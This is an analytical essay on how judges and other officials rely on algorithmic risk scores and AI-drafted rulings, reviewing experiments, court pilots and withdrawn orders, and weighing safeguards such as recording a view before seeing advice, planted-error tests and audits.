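### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

Under Maryland's advisory sentencing guidelines, a court professional fills in a worksheet that produces a recommended sentence, and the judge can depart from it. Mistakes on the worksheet sometimes produce a recommendation that doesn't fit the facts of the case. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) uses these mistakes to separate the influence of the recommendation from that of the facts. The guidelines involve no AI, but a judge given a wrong recommendation faces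 much the same problem whether a person or an AI system produced it.

Suppose two men commit similar robberies that call for a recommendation of five years, but one man's worksheet wrongly shows three. If judges tend to give shorter sentences in cases like his, the recommendation must have influenced them. This reasoning assumes that the errors are accidental. If officials adjusted worksheets to match the sentence they expected, the recommendation would reflect the judge's view rather than shaping it.

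Errors in the recommendations changed sentences for drug and violent offenses. For violent offenses, judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low but discounted those that were too high. A 2011 working-paper version reports that about 10% of the recommendations contained errors, and that for drug offenses the recommendation itself accounted for roughly half of the overall link between recommended and actual sentences. For example, if each extra month recommended usually went with 0.8 extra months in the sentence, the recommendation itself would account for about 0.4 of those months. For violent offenses, the effect was similar when the recommendation was too high and stronger when it was too low.

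Lawyers' incentives may explain part of this difference. A defense lawyer has good reason to check a recommendation that looks too high, but none to complain about one that is too low. The prosecutor could object to a low recommendation, but may not want to reopen a plea deal. Judges may also welcome a reason to be lenient.

These errors should have been unusually easy to catch, because anyone with the facts of the case could have redone the calculation. A wrong risk score is harder to spot, since even a correct calculation may produce a bad prediction. The mistakes in Maryland had little effect on how long people spent in prison, but only because parole boards later offset them. Later review cannot do the same for a defendant who loses a job after a wrong bail recommendation leads to a week in jail.

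Prison officials in Catalonia seem to depart from a risk tool even less often than judges do. The tool, RisCanvi, rates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials defer too much, because prisoners rated as high risk may still be much more likely to reoffend than the average prisoner, and the 3.2% covers all ratings, including low ones that may have been right. But the system doesn't show officials the 18% figure, so they may take "high risk" to mean that reoffending is much closer to certain.

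### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Agudo and colleagues modeled an experiment on RisCanvi, where an official sees the rating and presses one button to confirm it or another to change it. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases, about a homicide, threats and trespassing. Each case came with seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants saw the rating before they judged each case, and the others saw it afterwards.

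In this experiment and a follow-up, Agudo and colleagues found that wrong ratings made people's judgments less accurate, particularly when people saw the rating first. Participants needed no technical knowledge to notice the mistake, because it contradicted the evidence they had just read. However, each person in the first experiment saw only one wrong rating, straight after two correct ones. People who work with a system for months might come to trust it less or more.

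Most experiments use a tool that, like those used in courts, is sometimes wrong. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 paid online participants in the United States each read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant, if released, would miss court or be arrested again. Some participants also saw the prediction of a statistical model about as accurate as the tools that courts use.

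The model's predictions helped participants, but they would have done better to copy them. Participants wrongly rated 17.7% of the well-behaved defendants as likely to cause trouble without the predictions and 14.8% with them, compared with 10.1% for the model alone. On average, participants gave the model's advice a weight of 0.61, more than they gave their own view. They matched its prediction exactly in 41% of cases, and when they departed from it, they tended to make the prediction worse. Only 24% of the participants who saw the model's predictions outperformed the model.

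Participants also had little idea how well they were doing. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to perform. Their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases. Rating the model was hard because they never learned what the defendants did afterward. They could assess it only by whether its predictions seemed plausible, as judges often must.

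The model's influence also depended on the defendant's race. When it predicted a higher risk than unaided participants did, participants who saw its prediction gave it an average weight of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The model did not use race, so people can introduce a racial difference by choosing when to accept its advice.

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found much less influence. Their 103 participants, most of them former jurors, predicted whether 50 defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years. After each answer, they saw a program's prediction and could revise the answer. They changed only 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6%, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

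The 7% figure that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite as a sign of modest influence includes 3,692 answers that already matched the program's. Participants could switch to the program's answer only in the 1,458 cases where they had disagreed with it, and they did so in 340 of these, or 23%. The other 50 changes were away from the advice. The answers were also yes or no, so a participant who went from 80% sure to 55% sure would count as unmoved.

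Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that lenient predictions had a stronger effect than harsh ones. However, when their table is limited to cases where people disagreed, harsh predictions appear to have had the stronger effect.

| The program predicted | Participants who disagreed at first | Participants who disagreed afterward | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 309 | 229 | 26% |
| No reoffending | 1,149 | 939 | 18% |

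Lenient predictions changed more answers because participants had many more chances to follow them. The table is evidence against the idea that people accept lenient advice more readily. It doesn't prove that harsh advice is harder to resist, because the two groups of cases differed in other ways.

### What lay participants can show about judges

Experiments with members of the public can show how people in general respond to a wrong recommendation. Researchers can deliberately give volunteers wrong advice, which a court could hardly do in a real defendant's case. The Dane County trial had real judges, but nobody knew in advance which recommendations were mistaken.

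Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that lay people are preferable to judges as study participants, because judges differ in experience, local practice and familiarity with such tools. This argument isn't very convincing, because randomly assigning judges to groups would balance these differences on average. The practical difficulty is finding enough judges to take part.

Judges share many ordinary biases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which professional judges or jurors were susceptible to anchoring, hindsight and the way a question was framed. They also describe a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. If judges can rely that heavily on a prosecutor, their training doesn't make them immune to the influence of a computer's recommendations.

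The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over from volunteers to judges. Maryland's judges seemed to cope better with errors in the kinds of cases they saw most often, while a volunteer may never have thought about bail before. Volunteers also see only a few lines about each case, whereas judges have other facts that might help them spot a mistake, as well as irrelevant details that might mislead them.

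Volunteers also have little at stake, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to imitate a judge's incentives with money. Participants became more responsive to the advice when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for accurate predictions. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. Still, it fits the evidence that judges respond to the risk of blame, and it suggests that pressure to comply can affect behavior even when an incentive to be accurate does not.

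### Recording a view before seeing the advice

The safeguard with the best experimental support is to make people commit to an answer before they see the tool's. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared it with several alternatives. Their 1,156 participants in the bail task each estimated the risk of 40 defendants. The score for each estimate was

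score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested again and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% for someone who stays out of trouble scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| The defendant's profile only | 0.750 |
| The profile and the tool's prediction together | 0.774 |
| The profile first: answer before the tool's prediction | 0.772 |
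| The profile first: answer after the tool's prediction | 0.782 |
| The tool alone | 0.803 |

People who answered before seeing the tool's prediction, and could then revise, scored better than any other group, though still worse than the tool. But about two-thirds of their advantage over unaided participants appeared in their first answers. Green and Chen suggest that seeing predictions on earlier cases had trained them, so their first answers were not entirely independent of the tool.

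Participants may have learned more from the tool about how common misconduct was than about how to tell one defendant from another. About 32% of the defendants in the sample missed court or were arrested again, so a person who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.781, almost the same as the best group. A judge who has handled thousands of bail cases may have less to learn about how common misconduct is.

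The safeguard also appeared to reduce racial differences. When participants saw the profile and prediction together, their departures from the tool were on average 2.3 percentage points harsher for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap was 0.6 points among people who answered before seeing the prediction.

The evidence on wrong advice comes from Agudo and colleagues and from an earlier experiment they describe, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. Participants in the earlier experiment had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who had answered before seeing it followed it less often and did better than people who saw it immediately, though neither group avoided the mistake completely.

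People can also hold on to a first answer when the advice is right. Grgić-Hlača's participants kept their answer in 1,118 of the 1,458 cases where they disagreed with the program, although the program was right about 68% of the time and they were right about 60%. A court that adopted this safeguard might therefore accept fewer recommendations, both good and bad. It would gain most where the tool makes serious mistakes that a judge can recognize from the file.

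It would also have to hide the recommendation until the judge had recorded a view. In the mid-Atlantic city, one written report contained both the facts and the recommendation, so judges could hardly have avoided seeing the recommendation.

### Changing what the advice contains

A court could show the judge a probability without a recommendation. Kentucky's experience gives this some support, since the recommendation there seems to have had an effect beyond that of the risk levels. However, a probability alone can still anchor the judge. The participants in *Disparate Interactions* saw only a probability, and it had a weight of 0.61.

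A bare probability can also change how much weight people give to risk. Officials often have to balance risk against other goals, such as a defendant's liberty, as Green and Chen (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. In their experiment with 2,140 lay participants, a risk score made people in the bail task more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. A judge might therefore predict misconduct more accurately and still make a worse decision by giving too little weight to the other goals.

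Another option is to give advice only when it is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a bail experiment in which people first made their own prediction. A second model then estimated whether the tool's prediction was likely to be more accurate than the person's, and showed it only if so. This worked better than showing the advice at a fixed point in every case. In a real court, judges might start to treat the absence of advice as a signal, as Virginia's judges seem to have done when the low-risk box was empty. If advice appeared only when the judge was predicted to be wrong, it would also put pressure on the judge each time it appeared.

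Written warnings are a simpler safeguard, and Wisconsin has required them for COMPAS scores since the Loomis case. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports a test in which people sorted patterns of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. People without AI misclassified 4% of those patterns. People with AI misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had been warned that it could make mistakes. A second phase tested whether people had absorbed the AI's bias, and the error rates were 24% without the warning and 15% with it. The warning did little while people were seeing the wrong advice, but it may have kept some of them from learning the AI's mistakes. Legal decisions are far more complicated than this visual task, so these figures are at most a reason to doubt that warnings at the top of a report will protect a defendant.

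Feedback on how cases turned out did not help people learn when to trust a tool in two studies. In Green and Chen's comparison of safeguards, it cancelled nearly all the benefit of the advice, lowering the average score to 0.751. Many participants began to predict 0% or 100% after they learned the first outcome, which could only be yes or no. Feedback made no difference in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Judges would get even less from it, because they learn some outcomes months later and never learn others.

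### Explanations that judges set aside

Many AI policies call for systems to explain their output so that people can notice bad reasoning. Green and Chen tested such explanations by listing the features that had raised or lowered each defendant's predicted risk. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. In the bail task, participants who saw them relied less on the tool when its predictions were better.

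Yacoby, Green and colleagues interviewed eight judges in two American states who already used the Public Safety Assessment (*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, 2022). The judges thought aloud as they decided invented bail cases. They first saw the defendant's record and the tool's recommendation, and then an explanation of what would have changed that recommendation. An explanation might show, for example, that the tool would have suggested lighter supervision if the defendant had missed one fewer hearing.

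A counterfactual explanation is meant to show how sensitive a tool's recommendation is to changes in the facts of a case. If a tool recommends detention rather than release only because of one old missed hearing, a judge might want to find out why the person missed it.

None of the judges used the counterfactuals this way during the exercise. At first they mistook the imagined changes for new facts about the defendant, and some revised their decisions. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them and returned to their original decisions. The last four judges received a longer briefing with examples, and nearly all of them could then explain what a counterfactual was, but they still used the counterfactuals in the same way as the others.

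Yacoby and colleagues attribute this to legal training. Lawyers often consider what would have happened if someone had acted differently, such as whether a driver going more slowly would still have hit a pedestrian. They don't usually ask how a court should treat the same person with a different past. The initial confusion is also dangerous, because a judge could detain someone over a conviction that exists only in the explanation.

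Eight judges, who got through about four cases each, are too few to show how most judges would react. The interviews also don't show that the judges made mistakes by ignoring the explanations, since nobody had established which recommendations were wrong. One judge did say a very large jump after a small change would raise doubts about the tool. Explanations shown only in such cases might get more attention than explanations shown for every defendant.

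The judges' comments on the tool show how uneven their control was. One considered it invalid for domestic violence cases and said they never looked at the recommendations. Another usually accepted very high or very low scores and examined the file more closely when the score was in the middle. A third said that trainers had asked judges to go along with the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate the program, although the tool's promoters say that judges are free to depart from it.

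### Pauses, planted errors and audits

A forced pause is meant to make judges think about a case before they accept a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of their task that showed the AI's suggestion only after 30 seconds. Together, their designs for slowing people down reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants most disliked the designs that worked best. A judge with 40 bail cases a day would lose 20 minutes to such pauses, and could spend them reading the next file instead of thinking about the current case.

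Planted errors would measure whether judges notice wrong recommendations, which override rates can't measure. Airports already use a version of this method, in which software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A court could give judges closed or invented cases, some with a recommendation that experienced colleagues agree is wrong. The third case in Agudo's experiment was a test of this kind.

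The test would have to include correct recommendations too, because a judge who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. It would also need many cases. If a judge catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the judge's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The results would therefore be more informative about a whole court than about one judge. Judges who know they are being tested may also be more careful than usual. Courts could use the same cases for training, which a trial in Pakistan has tested with judges who use generative AI.

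A court could audit real decisions by drawing a random sample of cases in which the judge followed the recommendation and giving the files to a second judge with the recommendation removed. Judges often disagree without any tool, so the court would also need to know how often two judges differ on similar cases when neither has seen a recommendation. If the second judge decided 20 out of 100 audited cases differently, compared with 5 out of 100 without the tool, the audit would strongly suggest that the tool was influencing decisions.

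An audit is much simpler when a recommendation follows from fixed rules. Maryland could have found its wrong recommendations by recalculating the worksheets, and software could now do this before the judge sees the worksheets. For a points-based risk tool, recalculating the score would catch a miscounted conviction but not a badly chosen cut-off.

### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran several of these experiments with Yiling Chen, argues in his 2021 survey of oversight policies that governments allow risky tools on the understanding that a human will catch the mistakes. The evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. In his view, the rules therefore create a false sense of security, make flawed tools look acceptable, and let agencies and vendors blame the human when something goes wrong.

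The Loomis ruling illustrates the reasoning that Green objects to. The Wisconsin court allowed COMPAS partly because judges would use their discretion about each defendant's score. Green and Chen reply that such discretion requires judges to recognize a poor prediction, and that their participants could not do so under any of the conditions they tried.

Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. He does not propose to let the tools decide alone, but he would move the burden of proof from the judge, who has to find the error, to the institution that bought the tool.

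Judges often depart from the recommendations of risk tools, so they do not simply approve everything. But judges can depart often and still be poor at spotting errors, as most were in the mid-Atlantic city, which supports Green's claim about their ability. The Dane County results are better evidence against Green than the frequent departures are, because judges there imposed less needless bail than the tool would have.

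Another reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. A defendant can explain herself to a judge, and the judge has to answer for the decision. These are good reasons to keep a human in charge even if the human's predictions are no better than the tool's. But they aren't reasons to believe the tool is safe, and Green complains that policies treat them as if they were.

His proposal also has drawbacks. While an agency gathers its evidence, judges continue to decide without the tool, and unaided judges make many mistakes. A strict standard of proof could keep out a tool that would have helped. The gaps in CEPEJ's self-assessment form suggest that institutional review, like a judge's signature, can be a mere formality.

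Green argues persuasively that a right to override does not by itself show that mistakes will be caught. The experiments provide weaker support for abandoning human review, because they mostly tested novices with short profiles, and the order in which people saw the advice made a measurable difference.

### Whether human authority makes a decision seem fair

The claim that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable is partly about public opinion. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to it in two experiments with 7,651 participants. The experiments described sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

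People tend to see a machine's decisions as less fair than a human judge's. This gap closed when a human had final authority, even if that person barely scrutinized the recommendation. It closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. If the public is as satisfied with a judge who glances at the screen as with one who studies the file, careful review gains a court little public trust. Such review takes time, and a ministry under pressure to cut delays could reduce it without much complaint.

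The participants were judging descriptions of other people's cases, though. A defendant who spends a month in jail after a two-minute hearing may care a lot about how closely the judge looked. People may also have good reasons to value final human authority in itself, since it leaves someone to appeal to and to blame. The result shows that nominal human control can reassure people, but not that they would stay reassured if they knew how many errors such a review misses.

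Courts seldom tell the public how carefully judges review AI recommendations. The statement that "a judge makes every decision" is true whether the review is careful or careless. Publishing a figure such as the share of planted errors that a court's judges caught in the past year would help the public tell the difference.

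## Judges working from text written by generative AI

A risk score gives a judge one recommendation to accept or reject. A draft ruling also recommends an outcome, but it comes with a selection of facts, authorities and the reasons for the result. This makes a bad recommendation harder to notice and the judge's control harder to measure.

### Why a draft is harder to refuse than a score

Courts usually expect judges to explain their decisions, and having to write the reasons may alert a judge that the case for a decision is weak. An AI-generated draft removes this check because it already supplies the reasons. A judge can meet the duty to give reasons by signing the draft, but has to work out different reasons to reject it.

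A draft also contains many choices that don't look like recommendations. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, calls them "micro-judgments". Her examples include which filing to read first, how to order the events, which facts deserve most attention and which case is most relevant. None of these choices decides the case, but each makes some conclusions easier to reach. Today's AI tools make these choices in seconds and present a polished answer, which she considers far more dangerous than invented citations.

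A judge can accept all the choices in an AI-generated draft by leaving the text alone, but rejecting them takes many small edits, each of which may require going back to the case file.

Generative AI makes it easier to reject the outcome a draft recommends. A prosecutor who disagreed with a draft from Prometea had to rewrite it or start again. A judge using a current language model can get a draft of the opposite ruling within minutes, but still needs a reason to ask for one.

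Counting overrides says little about control over a draft. Suppose that three judges each receive a 40-paragraph draft that dismisses a claim.

| What the judge does | Outcome changed | Paragraphs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites 20 paragraphs to improve the style | No | 50% |
| Corrects a misread contract and allows the claim | Yes | 5% |
| Checks every source and agrees with the draft | No | 0% |

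The amount of text a judge changes in an AI-generated draft is a poor measure of how far the judge departed from it or how carefully the judge checked it. Polishing the style can change ten times as much text as reversing the result. If a judge checks the whole draft and finds nothing to change, the record of edits is the same as if the judge had signed it unread.

### A precedent missing from the memo

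Before a hearing, judges often read a bench memo, which summarizes the case and the law and may suggest a result. Suppose a warehouse worker sues her employer for firing her after she complained about unsafe shelving. The law protects workers who "report" a danger, but she only told her manager in person. An AI-written memo cites eight cases in which judges required a written report and recommends dismissing her claim. It omits last year's appeal court ruling that a spoken complaint is enough. The AI tool missed that ruling because it searched for "report", while the court had called the complaint a "warning".

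A careful judge looks up all eight cases and finds that they exist, the quotations are accurate and the memo describes them fairly. Citation-checking software shows no warning either, because the appeal court did not name the older cases. But the memo omits a ninth case that matters. Checking the memo's citations can expose an invented case, but not one that was left out. The judge could find the missing case only by searching independently, by already knowing it or by hearing about it from the worker's lawyer, if the worker has one.

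In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) asked an AI agent to analyze public comments on the repeal of US environmental regulations. In 18 minutes, it searched about 88,800 comments and produced a structured memo with citations. Its log showed that it had retrieved only the top 10 results for each search, so it could have missed an objection that only one group had raised. A judge who read the memo without the log would not have known about this limit.

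People miss relevant material too. Justice Stephen Breyer attached a list of federal officials with special job protection to a 2010 dissent. Ho and Martin describe a test in which a Stanford research system took less than an hour to find 93% of the officials on that list and at least eight more who plausibly belonged there. One of them held a post whose protection the Supreme Court later struck down. A judge could similarly use AI to look for authority against a memo's conclusion. That search should start from the parties' arguments, because a search based on the memo's wording could miss any case the memo missed.

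### How many judges use generative AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 judges chosen at random from the 1,738 in the main US federal courts below the Supreme Court. Of the 112 who replied, about 60% had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly.

Only two of the 110 judges who answered a question about how they used AI reported using it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at about 16%. Five judges said AI informed their decisions, and two said they used it to make decisions.

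These figures are rough. With 112 replies, chance could move the 60% figure by about 9 percentage points either way, and the 78% of judges who didn't reply may differ from those who did. Only six appeals judges answered. Some respondents may not have wanted to admit using AI, and others seem to have answered carelessly, since 15 who said they didn't use AI in their work had earlier reported using a particular tool. The survey is also a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

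Judges may not know how much AI-written text reaches them. A third of the judges surveyed permitted their staff to use AI, 20% formally prohibited it, and 24% had no official policy. Some did not know whether their staff used it. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to underreport their staff's use than overreport it.

The judges preferred AI tools built into legal databases to general chatbots. Access to real cases helps these tools avoid inventing cases, but it doesn't guarantee a complete answer. In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked a Westlaw tool to compare ten states' laws on open government meetings. For Pennsylvania, it described a law on municipal pensions instead, and it gave no answer for Tennessee. Claude Fable 5, a general model, also made mistakes, but its answers were substantially more complete and accurate for at least seven of the ten states.

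State courts are cautious about AI. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, 17% of them use generative AI and 70% prohibit employees from using AI tools for court business. The institute also reproduces a National Center for State Courts scale that rates drafting opinions as a "moderate" risk, which calls for active checks of accuracy, and pretrial risk assessment as a "high" risk, which calls for human review and a human final decision. The missing precedent suggests that "moderate" is too low for a draft that proposes an outcome, because a judge could check its accuracy thoroughly and still reach the wrong result.

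### An AI clerk in California

Two of California's largest courts are testing Learned Hand, a tool that drafts orders and research memos, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In Los Angeles, six civil judges and their research attorneys use it to research the law, summarize motions and draft tentative rulings. That pilot began in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000. In Riverside County, seven attorneys who assist judges have access, mainly for research memos, and the court says they don't use it for tentative rulings.

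A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California judge may publish before a hearing so that the parties can argue against it. When an AI tool helps draft the ruling, the parties have a chance to catch its mistakes, but the judge arrives at the hearing with a written position that the tool helped form. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles County tool can use samples of a judge's writing. A draft in the judge's own style could save editing time, but it may be harder to read critically.

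California's statewide rule on generative AI requires judges and court staff to take reasonable steps to verify that AI-generated material is accurate. The Los Angeles court told CalMatters that it evaluates the AI tool Learned Hand by the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. Those standards apply to the tool's work and don't establish what a judge has to do before signing a draft, such as searching for contrary cases.

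The parties may never learn that the judge used the tool. Both courts require disclosure only if generative AI wrote the entire document, so a judge who rewrites one paragraph of a ten-page draft would not have to disclose anything. Both courts also refused to tell CalMatters whether litigants knew about tests on their cases. A Los Angeles spokesperson said the tests used motions that judges had already decided, but the contract allows tests on live cases. Lawyers who knew that software had written a tentative ruling might check it differently, for example by looking for cases it omitted.

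The Los Angeles contract also lets the court use the tool for some criminal matters, including motions to exclude evidence and petitions from people who want their convictions reviewed. One judge, who spoke anonymously, heard colleagues suggest that the tool could one day write tentative decisions on claims of racial bias. The judge feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The court says it has no plans for this use, although the contract permits it.

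### The trial in Pakistan

The largest experiment with generative AI in courts took place in Pakistan. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) studied 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, who had volunteered for courses at the national judicial academy. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. Two groups got JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, but only one of them received training in using it for judicial work.

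| Group | Judges | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | Six lectures on using the tool and checking its answers | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT with general training | 180 | Six lectures on law and technology | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | The same general lectures | None | None |

In the later survey, 55% of judges in the control group said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week, compared with about 68% of judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training. The trial therefore measures the effect of JudgeGPT and its training, not the difference between judging with AI and judging without it.

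JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 rulings and statutes by keyword and adds the ten best-matching passages to the judge's question. It is instructed to cite only cases from the material provided. This should reduce invented citations, but a contrary precedent that ranks eleventh would be left out.

Courts where more judges had JudgeGPT and targeted training resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that in a district with median exposure, where about 20% of judges had both, the number of cases resolved each year rose by 1,848, or 6.3%. The estimate covers only the first 487 judges trained, because court statistics were available only up to 2024. Judges did not report working longer hours.

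The 6.3% figure is less secure than the results on use. The researchers chose at random which volunteers got the tool, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random. Districts with many volunteers may have changed for other reasons in 2024, when the number of cases resolved nationally rose by half. The effect is also surprisingly large. If it came entirely from the trained 20% of judges, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases (6.3 / 0.20). Yet between March and August 2024, even active users had only 10 to 24 conversations a month with JudgeGPT, while the average judge decided more than 100 cases a month. The paper's data summary also lists the maximum share of trained judges in a district as 48, which is impossible for a share. This may be only a labeling mistake, but it is another reason to treat the figure as provisional.

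The researchers found no sign that the additional rulings were worse. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. Opinions that judges had submitted through the courses showed no clear change in length, readability or the number of legal arguments. A language model compared each judge's opinions from before and after the training. It rated the later ones higher about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42% of the time for the control group. The difference is only weakly significant. The model might also be biased toward AI-written prose, although its choices matched those of two Pakistani lawyers about 71% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other.

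None of these measures shows whether judges kept their independent judgment. A judge who signed every draft unread could close more cases, issue clear rulings and face few appeals, as long as the drafts were good. A bad ruling may not lead to an appeal if the loser can't afford one or doesn't notice the mistake. It is also too early to know how many of the appeals will succeed.

The chat records show more about how much control judges kept. On average, about 55% of a judge's use was asking for information, such as what a legal term means. In another 17%, the judge had already decided what the text should say and wanted help writing it. About 18% was what Mehmood and colleagues call substantive delegation, in which the judge supplied little beyond the facts and asked the tool to choose the outcome, work out the reasoning or write the ruling. One judge described a dispute between two brothers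 over a family business and asked what the "fate" of the case should be.

Compared with the general course alone, targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT more for editing their own text and for summaries, and less for open legal questions, where invented answers are a greater risk. Edited text is easier to check because the judge can compare it with the original. Judges with targeted training also more often made the decision themselves and asked JudgeGPT to put it into words.

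The researchers classified conversations using only the judges' prompts. The paper has no figures on how many drafts judges accepted, edited or rejected. Judges may have asked for a ruling and then discarded it, or asked an innocent question and copied the answer into a judgment. Comparing the saved chats with the final rulings could help show how judges used the tool's replies, at least for the opinions the researchers collected.

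Use of JudgeGPT also declined. In March 2025, 692 of its 1,326 registered users logged in, but in May 2026 only 234 of 1,531 did. The risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia lost influence over time too. With JudgeGPT, however, some judges may have moved to newer AI systems, which its records would not show.

### Two withdrawn orders

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges about the errors, and they explained them in letters to the office that oversees the federal courts.

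A law school intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025). The ruling, in a securities case, included quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. A law clerk in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile information from the case docket, according to Wingate's letter, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the case and cited sworn statements by people who had not appeared in it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

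Both chambers had checks that should have stopped these drafts. Neals's policy already prohibited using generative AI to research or draft opinions, but the intern ignored it and told nobody. Both chambers also released the rulings without their usual review, Reuters (2025) reports. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the judges signed the final versions. Each judge had complete formal control over his ruling, but his signature didn't show that he had checked it.

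Afterward, Neals introduced a written ban on AI and several levels of review, according to Particle News' *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders*. Wingate now requires a second, independent review and printed copies of every cited case attached to the final draft. The printed copies should expose invented cases and quotations, but they would not have helped the judge in the warehouse example, where every cited case was real. A second reviewer could find the missing precedent only by searching for it, not just by checking the draft.

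In both cases, lawyers found the mistakes after the rulings came out. Grassley worried that the truth might never have emerged if the litigants had been poor or had represented themselves. This reliance on lawyers to catch mistakes matters most in small, repetitive cases, where people often have no lawyer and courts have the most to gain from automatic drafts.

### How far AI resembles a law clerk

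Judges relied on other people's drafts long before generative AI. A clerk typically reads the record, frames the issues, finds the authorities and writes a memo or a first draft. Few people conclude that the clerk decided the case. One judge in the federal survey applied the same reasoning to AI and did not care where an argument came from as long as it was correct.

Dominguez Braswell concedes part of this comparison. A clerk's memo also doesn't show the early choices behind it, and she could not reconstruct all the choices that shaped one of her own rulings. So a judge who signs a clerk's memo without thinking gives up control, just like one who does the same with an AI draft.

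A clerk's draft differs from an AI's mainly in how it is supervised. A judge chooses a clerk, works with them for months and learns their weaknesses. They can discuss the case before the clerk starts writing, as the arbitrator did with his assistant in the South African case. The judge can also ask what the clerk searched for, and a good clerk will object if the judge seems to be wrong. In Wingate's chambers, several lawyers were involved in the standard review of a draft, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Clerks also risk their jobs and reputations. One judge in the federal survey would fire anyone who cited an invented case.

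Judges' experience with clerks may also prepare them badly for AI errors. In the ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame*, the former federal judge Shira Scheindlin says she has never heard of a judge or clerk making up a case. A judge who trusts a clerk may therefore check the reasoning but assume the sources are real. Fluent writing and detailed citations usually suggest that a person has done the research, but a language model can produce both without having searched thoroughly.

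Shared tools also make the same mistake in many courts. Suppose 100 judges hear cases like the warehouse worker's, and each judge's clerk has a 10% chance of missing the new precedent. About 10 rulings will be wrong and 90 right, and the conflict between them will alert lawyers and appeal courts. If all 100 judges use one AI tool that misses the precedent, and nobody searches elsewhere, all 100 rulings will be wrong, and their agreement will make the mistake look like settled law.

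Courts can test an AI tool much more thoroughly than they can test a clerk. They could give it several hundred motions that judges have already decided, count the relevant cases it omits and repeat the test after every update. Shlomo Klapper, the founder of Learned Hand, told CalMatters that this is an advantage over humans, though the company had not published its own test results. A court that ran such tests would know how often the tool leaves out something important, which few judges know about their clerks.

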